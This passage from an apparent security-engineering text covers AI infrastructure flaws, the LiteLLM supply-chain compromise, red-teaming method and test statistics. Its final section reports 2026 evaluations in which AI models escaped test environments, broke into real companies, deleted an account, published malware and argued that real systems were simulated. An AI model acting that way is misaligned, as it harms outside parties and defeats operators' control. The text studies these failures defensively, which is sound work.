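The flaw was serious because any caller who knew the block's name could use the block. A reviewer who saw only the error message might have rated it Low. A design review can catch this kind of flaw by asking, for every name or number that a caller supplies, how the server checks that the caller may use it. The server should also write error details to a log and give the caller only a reference number.

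Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May, and NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. NVIDIA's September *Security Bulletin* (2025) disclosed another flaw that could let an attacker find the same memory block and crash the server, so the first fix evidently hadn't blocked every way of finding it.

The other set is a clear case for static analysis. In Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025), an engineer who had joined the firm less than a month earlier describes running Semgrep, a free scanning tool, on Triton's source code as a training exercise, using publicly available rules. One rule flagged several places where the amount of memory Triton reserved on the stack, a small area for short-term data, depended on the incoming request. A caller could make that amount large enough to crash the server.

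The engineer first thought the warning was only theoretical, because a normal request needs very little of this memory. After further manual work, the engineer found that a caller could increase the amount by sending a request in many small pieces. The two resulting flaws each scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, although the engineer tried and failed to use the crash to take control of the server. Most of Triton's functions also required no login by default.

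At least one of the flaws had been in the code for more than five years. NVIDIA may never have run such a rule, or someone may have seen the warning and dismissed it, as the engineer nearly did. Scanners produce many false alarms, so a team needs a policy for uncertain warnings. Fixing the code without waiting for proof of an attack was sensible here because the repair took only a few lines. NVIDIA moved the data to a larger area of memory, made the server return an error when memory runs out, and added tests to keep the pattern from coming back.

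A fuzzer could have found the crash too, but only if it varied how a request arrived as well as what it contained. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reported a flaw in November that is better suited to fuzzing. llama.cpp is a popular free program for running models on one's own computer, and an optional part of it spreads the work over several machines. That part skipped a safety check for data of one unusual size and could then write to memory it should not touch. Unusual sizes are among the first things a fuzzer tries. The flaw also shows that banning pickle is not enough, because this server crashed on plain data.

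### How a security scanner let attackers into LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free gateway that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface. Developers install it from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

They got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM ran it as part of its automatic build process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the company's explanation, which has three parts:

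- Tests, security scans and publishing all ran in one shared environment.
- That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing new versions.
- The build didn't fix which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up the compromised one.

The altered scanner could therefore read the publishing credentials, and the attackers used them to upload directly to PyPI. The public source code never changed, so no code review could have caught the attack. LiteLLM scanned its software, as an SDL recommends, but gave the scanner far more access than it needed.

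The malware in the compromised LiteLLM packages searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and database credentials, and sent them to an address that resembled one of the project's own. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, passed on reports that the code in version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, whether or not any program used LiteLLM. A gateway is an attractive target for credential theft because it usually holds the keys for every model provider its owner pays.

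LiteLLM's defences didn't detect the attack. According to the security company Trend Micro, people noticed it because a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself and crash a machine.

The two official accounts disagree about how long the dangerous packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI keeps the upload records and imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM's lower figure should do little harm, since LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC that day, over five hours after the first upload.

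### Pinning, signing and inventories

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched whatever version was newest. The remedy is to pin each dependency by naming the exact version to install. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, pinned its dependencies, and its users were unaffected. The company had pinned dependencies for its product but had not pinned the scanner in its build process.

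Pinning a package's version doesn't fully protect against malware. Until July 2026, someone with stolen credentials could add a new file to an old release on PyPI, so a team that had pinned that version might still have received malware. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its staff, who knew of no attack that had used this gap (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users can close the gap themselves with a lock file that also records each package's hash, so that the installer rejects any file with different contents.

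PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from the LiteLLM attack and a similar one on the package telnyx, which lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. A cooldown works only if someone else discovers the malware in that time, and better-written malware could easily have gone unnoticed for longer than three days. It also delays urgent fixes. In October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported flaws in LiteLLM itself and advised users to patch immediately. A team with a cooldown therefore needs an exception for security fixes, which some update tools make automatically.

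**Signatures** let users check where a release came from. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images and has adopted PyPI's "Trusted Publishers" system, which replaces long-lived publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly. The system can also attach a record showing that a release came through the project's usual process. The March upload bypassed that process, so a missing record would have warned any user who checked for one. Signing would have been much less useful if LiteLLM had kept the signing key in the same shared environment, because the attackers could have taken it too.

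**Inventories** of software components help companies find out whether an attack affected them. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every component in a program, with its exact version. Many victims had LiteLLM only because another package, such as a tool for building AI agents, had installed it. LiteLLM published scripts that search the logs of every build job from the day of the attack for the two bad versions. A company with an SBOM for each build could have searched its SBOMs instead. It needs one for each build because, without pinning, two builds of the same code on the same day could contain different versions.

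The shop could also restrict its gateway to contacting a short list of addresses. The malware would still have run and read the passwords, but it couldn't have sent them to the attackers' address. The shop can test all of this in an afternoon. A colleague changes one byte in a dependency and checks that the build fails, then has the gateway try to contact an address that isn't on the list. The colleague also times how long the team takes to name every system that contains a given version of LiteLLM.

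LiteLLM has since split its build process into four isolated environments and set up a group to write threat models and audit its dependencies. The choice of threat-modeling method will matter, because none of the three that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested covered the supply chain.

### Why the projects skipped these controls

In nearly every case, a suitable control existed before the flaw became public.

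| Flaw | Control | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle in network messages | A list of banned functions | Projects kept the calls, and some copied them from each other |
| Strangers able to reach internal connections | Secure defaults and a written assumption about the network | Developers left protection to the operator |
| Triton's use of stack memory | Static analysis | The pattern stayed in the code for years although free rules could find it |
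| Triton's shared memory | Design review | The server treated a name as permission |
| llama.cpp's skipped check | Fuzzing | Any fuzzing before release missed it |
| Altered LiteLLM packages | Pinned and signed dependencies, with an SBOM to find victims | LiteLLM pinned its product but not its scanner, and many users pinned nothing |

Oligo attributes this to AI developers caring most about performance and to fast-moving projects borrowing parts from each other. Documentation seldom warns that a function like recv_pyobj is dangerous, and AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones. Smith and Ingram give a similar explanation for unsafe model files, blaming a shortage of other formats and a community that mostly works on model performance. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and people were still finding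 models that used the same pickle weakness a year later.

At least for pickle, the shortage of developers' time is a better explanation than the need for fast software. Modular moved to msgpack quickly, and SGLang's developers have chosen the same format. The vLLM maintainers openly weighed the work of repairing an old engine against the small number of people likely to need it. Their decision was defensible because they published it and told those people what to do. SGLang's maintainers didn't reply to CERT/CC about several of the flaws, so its users had to rely on CERT/CC for advice.

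These projects also generally have no one who can stop a release, as Microsoft's security advisor can. Most of their code began as research or as a tool for a trusted group of machines, and no one had to approve it again when companies started running it for the public. Even Microsoft apparently didn't apply its process to Sarathi-Serve, which it built for research.

A company that uses such software can do the missing check itself. Before installing a new version of its model server, it can search the code for uses of pickle and similar functions on network connections, run the free static analysis rules, and try to connect to every open port from a machine that should have no access. If a check fails, the company keeps the old version unless the new one fixes a worse problem.

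## Testing software whose model gives varying answers

Checks on a model server have definite results, since a stranger either can or can't connect to a port. Tests of the model itself are less conclusive, because a hostile prompt that fails 99 times may work on the hundredth try. A team can still set a firm release rule, but the rule has to state which attacks the team tried and how often, and it should be based mainly on tests that don't depend on the model's answer.

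### Eight lessons from Microsoft's red team

Microsoft has had an AI Red Team since 2018. In its statement for the AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the team as independent of the groups that build the models and products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations, which had covered more than 100 products by October 2024. Some of the products were bare models, and others were assistants, plugins and features inside ordinary applications.

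The team describes each finding under five headings: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. For the shop's assistant, the actor might be a customer, the technique an instruction in a delivery note, the weakness a model that can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, and the impact a refund nobody approved. The actor can also be an ordinary user who sets off a harmful answer without meaning to. Testers start from the possible impact and work back to the attacks, so they don't spend time on attacks that would harm no one.

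The paper's eight lessons are, in short:

1. Find out what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. Simple attacks often work, so testers seldom need advanced mathematics.
3. Red teaming is different from running a safety benchmark.
4. Automation lets testers cover more of the risks.
5. Human judgement remains essential.
6. Harms such as biased answers are common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
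8. Nobody ever finishes securing an AI system.

Research on attacking models often assumes an attacker who can see the weights and calculate the best input. The red team had more success with cruder methods, such as rewording a request or writing instructions inside an image. Testers of a gateway should therefore attack the whole product through the same screen and API that customers use. The product's filters may block an attack that works on the bare model, and the product may have weaknesses that the bare model doesn't.

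These lessons are experienced people's judgements about their own work. The paper gives no overall success rates and doesn't show that its methods find more flaws than others would. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed the field and found little agreement on what "red teaming" covers. It concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A statement that a product "passed red teaming" therefore means little unless it includes the testers' goals, what access they had and how long they spent.

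### The outdated video component

One of the paper's five case studies, which involved no attack on a model, examined an application that used generative AI to process videos that users uploaded. The service passed each file to an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a free program that reads and converts almost any media format.

Some media files are playlists that hold only the addresses of a video's pieces. The old FFmpeg would fetch from addresses in an attacker's file. Its requests came from inside the service's network, so they could reach internal machines that refuse connections from the internet. This attack, server-side request forgery (SSRF), is older than generative AI. The testers scanned the application to learn which services it used, then uploaded a crafted file and checked the replies for details of internal resources, which an attacker could have used to gain further privileges.

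The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The update removed the known flaw, but the isolation does more in the long run because media programs handle hundreds of complicated formats and new flaws keep turning up. In July, InfoQ (2026) described another FFmpeg flaw, which an attacker can exploit just by delivering a media file. Researchers found the affected decoder switched on in every Linux package they tested before version 9.0. A team that had only updated FFmpeg after the red team's report would have been exposed again. Cutting off the network wouldn't necessarily stop the newer flaw from being exploited, but it would limit what an attacker could do with it.

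The red team shouldn't have been the first to find this flaw. Automatically checking an inventory of components against public lists of flaws would probably have caught the old version of FFmpeg in minutes. The threat model should also have listed FFmpeg as a process that opens strangers' files. The AI model mattered only because it gave people a reason to upload videos. If the shop later lets customers send photos of damaged goods, the program that opens those photos will also be model access code and should run without network access from the first day.

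### How many tries a test needs

If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1 percent of the time fails ten times in a row with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, so testers who try it ten times have only a 9.6 percent chance of seeing it work. They need 299 tries to raise that chance to 95 percent.

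The same formula gives the highest success rate still plausible after a run of failures. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced one or more successes at least 95 percent of the time.

| Tries | Chance of seeing a 1% attack at least once | Highest plausible rate if every try failed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 63% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
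| 3,000 | Almost certain | 0.1% |

For 100 tries or more, dividing three by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer.

The first row is worth remembering, because three repeats are common. In the chatbot trial by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, each hostile prompt ran three times. A prompt that failed all three could still work more than half the time. Their result for instructions hidden in retrieved documents comes from ten prompts, so 30 runs, and a success rate of 10 percent means about three successes. Even if the 30 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. (Their earlier figure of 75 percent would be 22 and a half runs out of 30, so the percentages must be rounded or counted in some other way.)

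Three successes in 30 runs could also mean that three prompts worked once each, or that one prompt worked every time. An attacker who finds a prompt that always works will reuse it, which makes the average over all ten prompts irrelevant.

An average success rate can also hide a dangerous prompt. Suppose a team runs 100 prompts three times each and none of the 300 tries succeeds. The average rate is probably below 1 percent. But if 99 of the prompts never work and one works 30 percent of the time, the average is only 0.3 percent, and all three runs of the dangerous prompt will fail about a third of the time. It makes sense to run a broad set of prompts a few times, then run those that came close to working 300 times each.

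The tries must also be independent. If the gateway saves answers and returns the saved copy when the same question is repeated, 300 tries count as only one. Testers should switch that feature off and start a new conversation for each try.

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1 percent for that mix of attacks against that version of the system. The test gives no bound for other attacks.

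### The order of tests for the shop's gateway

A team should begin with tests that take little effort and have definite results. There is little point in measuring how often a hostile note fools the model if anyone on the internal network can send requests directly to the refund tool.

| Step | Example | Same result every time? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorisation and quota tests | A support employee calls an administrator's function | Yes | The gateway refuses every forbidden request |
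| 2. Static analysis | A scan for unsafe deserialisation and unchecked sizes | Yes, with the same code, tool version and rules | No warning left without a decision |
| 3. Fuzzing | Malformed requests, with a fixed reply in place of the model | Only with the same starting seed and amount of work | No crash in an agreed time |
| 4. Penetration test | A skilled tester starts with an ordinary employee's account | No | No open Critical or Important flaw |
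| 5. Automated attack prompts | Instructions in the delivery notes of dummy orders | No | A maximum success rate over a stated number of tries |
| 6. Human red teaming | People try to get a wrong refund by any route | No | No open Critical or Important flaw |
| 7. Repeat tests | Steps 1 to 3 and 5 after a new model or prompt | As above | As above |

**Authorisation tests** should cover every combination of role and function. With four roles and twelve functions, that is 48 short tests, which a program can run on every change. The tests should also try to open one employee's conversations from another employee's account. If the quota is 100 questions an hour, a test should check that the gateway refuses the 101st. A second quota test should send several questions at once from an account with one question left, because a gateway that checks the count before updating it may let them all through.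 That fault depends on timing, so the test needs repeating even though no model is involved.

Static analysis and fuzzing don't need the real model. Testers can replace it with a small program that always returns the same text, which makes the tests faster and removes one source of variation. When the fuzzer finds a crash, the team should save the input that caused it as a permanent test, because that input usually causes the same crash again.

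The result of the **penetration test** depends on who does the testing, but individual findings in ordinary code are usually easy to repeat. If the tester is an AI agent, the team also has to make sure it can't reach anything outside the test network, since several such agents got into real companies' systems in 2026.

Two free tools suit the automated attack prompts. NVIDIA's garak quickly checks a model for old weaknesses by sending it known attack prompts. Microsoft's PyRIT, which Bullwinkel and colleagues use heavily, is a kit for building attacks. It has collections of prompts, converters that reword or encode them, and strategies in which a second model uses each answer to adapt the next attempt. Repeated automatic runs also let testers estimate how often a failure happens, which would take days by hand.

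PyRIT uses scorers to determine whether an attack worked, and some of them are language models that make mistakes. If a scorer misses half the successful attacks, 300 tries with no recorded success put the upper bound on the true success rate at about 2 percent instead of 1 percent. For the shop, counting the refund requests in the tool's log is more reliable than asking a model whether an answer looks harmful.

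**Human red teamers** come late because their time is the most expensive, and they should spend it on questions that a scorer can't settle. Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons for involving people: some subjects need an expert to judge the answer, harms differ between languages and cultures, and someone has to judge how an answer would affect a person in distress. In the shop, a tester might notice that the assistant presents a suspicious refund so confidently that a tired employee would approve it.

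**Repeat tests** are necessary after each change because earlier measurements may not apply to the changed software. A new sentence in the developers' instructions can change how the model treats a delivery note. Microsoft says the team behind its Bing chatbot updated its measurements whenever the product or a safeguard changed. A shop that rents its model should choose a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, so that the model can't change without the shop's knowledge. The time needed for repeat tests is manageable. Running 50 prompts 300 times each produces 15,000 questions, which take about two hours at ten seconds per question with 20 running at once.

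### What release rule follows

For code that works the same way every time, one failure should block the release. For results that depend on the model, the team should write down the attack set, the number of tries and the maximum number of successful attacks before testing starts. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attack works less than 1 percent of the time, the team can require no successes in 299 tries, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. It has to choose one of these in advance, because if it sees one success in 299 tries and then continues to 473, the software gets a second chance to pass and the confidence falls below 95 percent.

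Retesting until a version passes causes a similar problem. If an attack works exactly 1 percent of the time, the software will still pass the 299-try test about 5 percent of the time by luck. If a team rewords its instructions 20 times without lowering that rate and runs a new test after each change, the chance that at least one version passes is about 64 percent.

A 1 percent limit is also weak protection. At that rate, a customer who can place 300 orders with hostile notes has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Showing that an attack works less than once in a million tries would take about three million tries without a success. The shop can't run enough tests to show that the model is safe, so the model's resistance must not be the only thing that prevents a wrong refund.

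If a hostile note fools the model, the confirmation screen shows the employee a proposed refund that makes no sense, and the employee rejects it. The team can therefore set the acceptable success rate for hostile notes according to how many false proposals staff can handle without starting to approve them out of habit. With 20 hostile notes a week and a success rate of 1 percent, staff would see one false proposal about every five weeks. Testers should check the screen separately, using a stand-in for the model that asks for a wrong refund every time.

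Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's red team, take a similar view of what testing can achieve. Since nobody can guarantee that a model will never produce a certain output, they aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They recommend "break-fix" cycles, in which testers attack, developers repair, and testers attack again until the system is hard enough to break. This goal is sensible for an online shop, where a fraudster wants a profit, but less reassuring for model weights that a government would spend almost any amount to steal.

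### Why fixed attack sets flatter a defence

A fixed test set contains only attacks that were already known when it was assembled. Developers can study it, and a filter that recognises the wording of those attacks will score well even if a simple paraphrase gets past it. Real attackers study the filter before writing their attacks. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* showed that a defence against model copying looked effective until the copier responded with further training.

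A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers consistently find others, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). After a fix, the old jailbreak's success rate may fall to zero while the system remains about as easy to jailbreak as before.

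Fixed test sets also measure only the harms their makers thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarks mainly for this reason. A new model may have abilities that no existing benchmark covers, and the same answer can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A general benchmark wouldn't include false refunds, because few of the systems it tests can issue refunds.

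Fixed sets of attacks still show whether an old weakness has come back, and they allow a fair comparison between two versions. For the release decision, the team should add attacks that its developers haven't seen. It should also give a tester full knowledge of how the current defences work and a time limit, such as two days, to get around them. The team should report how long the first success took. After the release, it adds these attacks to the fixed set and needs new ones for the next test.

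### AI models as testers

AI models can also search the surrounding code for ordinary flaws. In April 2026 Microsoft's *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape* announced a plan to build advanced models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, into the SDL to find flaws and develop fixes. Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026) added that AI agents would act as attackers while developers were still writing the code. This kind of testing used to come near the end of the lifecycle, but the plan moves it into implementation.

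A month later, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* described MDASH, a scanner that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. It works in five steps:

1. It maps the code and the places where untrusted input can enter.
2. Agents search for flaws and give their evidence.
3. Other agents argue for and against each suspected flaw.
4. The scanner merges duplicates.
5. Where possible, it builds an input that triggers the flaw and runs it.

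The scanner had helped find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and login code, four of them Critical. One was a double-free, in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. The cause was spread over six files, and the best clue was that another part of the code handled the same situation correctly. That comparison would be hard to make with an ordinary static analysis rule.

In one test, MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a driver and raised no false alarms. The driver had never been public, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. But this was a single run on one small program. If the flaws are treated as a random sample, a true detection rate as low as 87 percent could plausibly have produced the same result.

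MDASH also found 96 percent of 28 known flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another, when it scanned versions from before the repairs. These figures probably overstate how well it finds flaws, because Microsoft built the agents by studying past flaws and their repairs, and wrote a special extension for the component with the 28 flaws. Microsoft says that the results don't predict how many future flaws the scanner will find.

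Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*, from June, is more useful because it analyses failures. On CyberGym, a public collection of 1,507 known flaws, MDASH's score had risen within weeks from 88 to 97 percent, counting crashes from flaws other than the intended one. It missed 52 cases:

- in 34, it failed to build an input that triggered the flaw
- in 10, it found the flaw and then wrongly rejected it as a false alarm
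- in 8, it never found the flaw

The ten wrong rejections show that a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can still discard real flaws. A team that sees only confirmed findings won't know when this happens, so someone should regularly read a sample of the rejected ones. CyberGym is also a fixed set, and Microsoft used its results to rebuild the scanner. In the benchmark, the scanner receives a short description of each flaw, which it wouldn't have for an unknown one. Microsoft acknowledges that real searches involve more uncertainty than any fixed benchmark.

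By June, MDASH's findings appeared next to proposed code changes and could stop a build, so they act as a release rule, at least for teams that turn on blocking. In July, Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) reported that the Windows team had added a second proving stage of its own to remove remaining false alarms.

An AI scanner can also give different results on the same code. When Microsoft reran the 52 missed cases with newer models, the models solved between 19 and 23 of them, depending on the combination. One clean scan of the shop's gateway is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A proven finding is much stronger evidence, because the team can keep the input that triggered it and run it on every later version.

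### More flaws than people can repair

A year ago Microsoft repaired about 100 flaws a month. It repaired more than 1,400 in October 2026 and 1,093 in November, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). The year's total passed 5,100, with about two-thirds from September through November. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase.

As with the early Windows bulletins, the count depends on how hard people look, so the rise doesn't mean that the code got worse. In May, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI was finding more flaws in code its staff had already studied closely, and that most of these flaws were of well-understood types. The SDL therefore covered the right kinds of flaws, but its tools and reviewers missed many of them.

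It is less clear how much danger the repairs have removed. CyberScoop's *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, who said AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". Only one of November's flaws was already under attack. But early testing is meant to repair flaws before anyone attacks them, so successful testing would also result in few attacks. Childs (2026) warns in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* that AI is better at working out a flaw from its repair than at finding it in software whose source code is secret, so customers who delay an update may be at greater risk once it is released.

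Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its Claude models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in free software that mostly depends on volunteers. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, some without prior review. Of those reported, 629, or about one in eight, had a fix.

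The 94 percent confirmation rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Reviewers also prioritize the findings that look most serious, so the rest may contain more false alarms. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who found one real vulnerability in five reports. Garrity also doubts the confirmation rate because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. That argument is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that someone already knew of the flaw.

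Garrity's claim about severity is better supported. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data for ranking flaws, but Anthropic's own figures also suggest that Claude overrates severity. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers agreed with a high or critical rating for 62 percent of 1,752 findings. If a company lets an AI scanner apply the bug bar by itself, many of the releases it blocks will be blocked for minor flaws, so a person should confirm the rating before it stops a release.

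Repairs are slow mostly because people have to make and check them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Organisations with staff for the work did better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier model had found 22 flaws in two weeks in March.

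The shop's developers are in a better position than most volunteers because they own the gateway's code. They can scan each change as they make it, which produces only a few findings at a time, and save the large scan of old code for a week when someone is free to deal with the results. They depend on outside maintainers to fix the model server and other components from outside the shop. If a scan finds a serious flaw in one of these, the shop may have to switch off the affected feature or isolate the component for months until the maintainers fix it.

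## Security tests in 2026 that reached real companies' systems

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers, so that they know which safeguards it needs. In 2026, models in some of these tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real companies' systems. The test environments had unintended internet access, and several of the models kept attacking despite strong evidence that their targets were real. Ordinary network controls would have blocked the internet access. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will stop when it sees such evidence, so a test environment has to be safe even when the model's judgement is poor.

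The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, built the environments. Anthropic's models ran without the filters that block hacking in its released products, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

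On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records and stopped its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. Anthropic made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

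The search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work and found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but they didn't say which systems were off limits.

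| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and its command to give up failed | Took control of an outside machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information | It used up its token allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The model couldn't find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
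| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the test gave access to the real internet | Published malware that 15 outside machines installed | The session timed out |

Anthropic is most concerned about the Mythos 5 run. The model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried to get money to pay for a phone number, including by looking for cryptocurrency, before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

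The 15 machines apparently all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

### How the tests came to be online

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Irregular and the AI companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, including how to run tests that normally use the internet. As with the exposed Ray servers, one party assumed the network was closed, and nobody was responsible for checking.

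Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the company normally checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real business, but missed an obscure domain in this case. Irregular traces what happened to "a single evaluation scenario". That fits the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic's other three incidents happened in different scenarios, so renaming one fictional company would not have prevented them.

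Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August. In Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a spokesperson says that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's security. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective.

Google's incidents happened in May. Its security engineering chief, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini used public information and guessed login details to get into three websites that it treated as part of the test, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In one run, the model tried passwords until one worked. In the other two, it found credentials in a public code repository. Google said Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

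### The evidence that the models disregarded

In July Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the original run in isolation. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions. It once wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", then concluded that the site was simulated, partly because the clock showed 2026.

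Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When there were stronger signs that the site was real, the model mentioned that possibility far more often but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

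Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, describing the company as real in its reasoning but assuming that the attack was authorised. It took some action against the company in 69 percent of unaltered replays. When Anthropic added a notice that access was forbidden, the rate fell to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

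Google, by contrast, doesn't consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned. Gemini did stop, which is in its favour, but a single case is weak evidence. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped, yet when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Google would need to run similar replays to show that Gemini usually stops.

Part of the problem with Mythos 5 came from a release decision. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

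Newer models took severely harmful actions less often. In 150 simulated tests per model, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 percent, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning described the environment as fake. Because it was fake, the figures may overstate the danger, but they are still far too high for a team to leave the environment unsealed.

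METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating all four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. In October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

### Why test environments get little scrutiny

A threat model usually starts with what a system must protect. A test environment has invented companies, dummy data and no customers, so a team can reasonably rate it low risk and spend its time on the live service. Anthropic acknowledges that a range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

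This works for ordinary test tools because they do only what they are set up to do. A fuzzer sends malformed requests to the address in its settings. If the target goes offline, the fuzzer reports an error. An AI agent in the same position may look for another target. It chooses its own methods, can keep going for hours, and in these tests had instructions to break into something.

The threat model therefore has to treat the model under test as a possible attacker and everyone outside the environment as someone to protect. Irregular says that most security tools protect an organisation from attackers, and few protect other people from a capable program inside it. On the data-flow diagram, the most important trust boundary is the environment's outgoing connection, which a team may have left out if it thinks the environment is sealed.

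### What the threat model would require

The environment should block every outgoing connection from every machine, except the connection to the model's own API. The internal research model got online through its target machines, so blocking connections only from the machine it started on would not have been enough.

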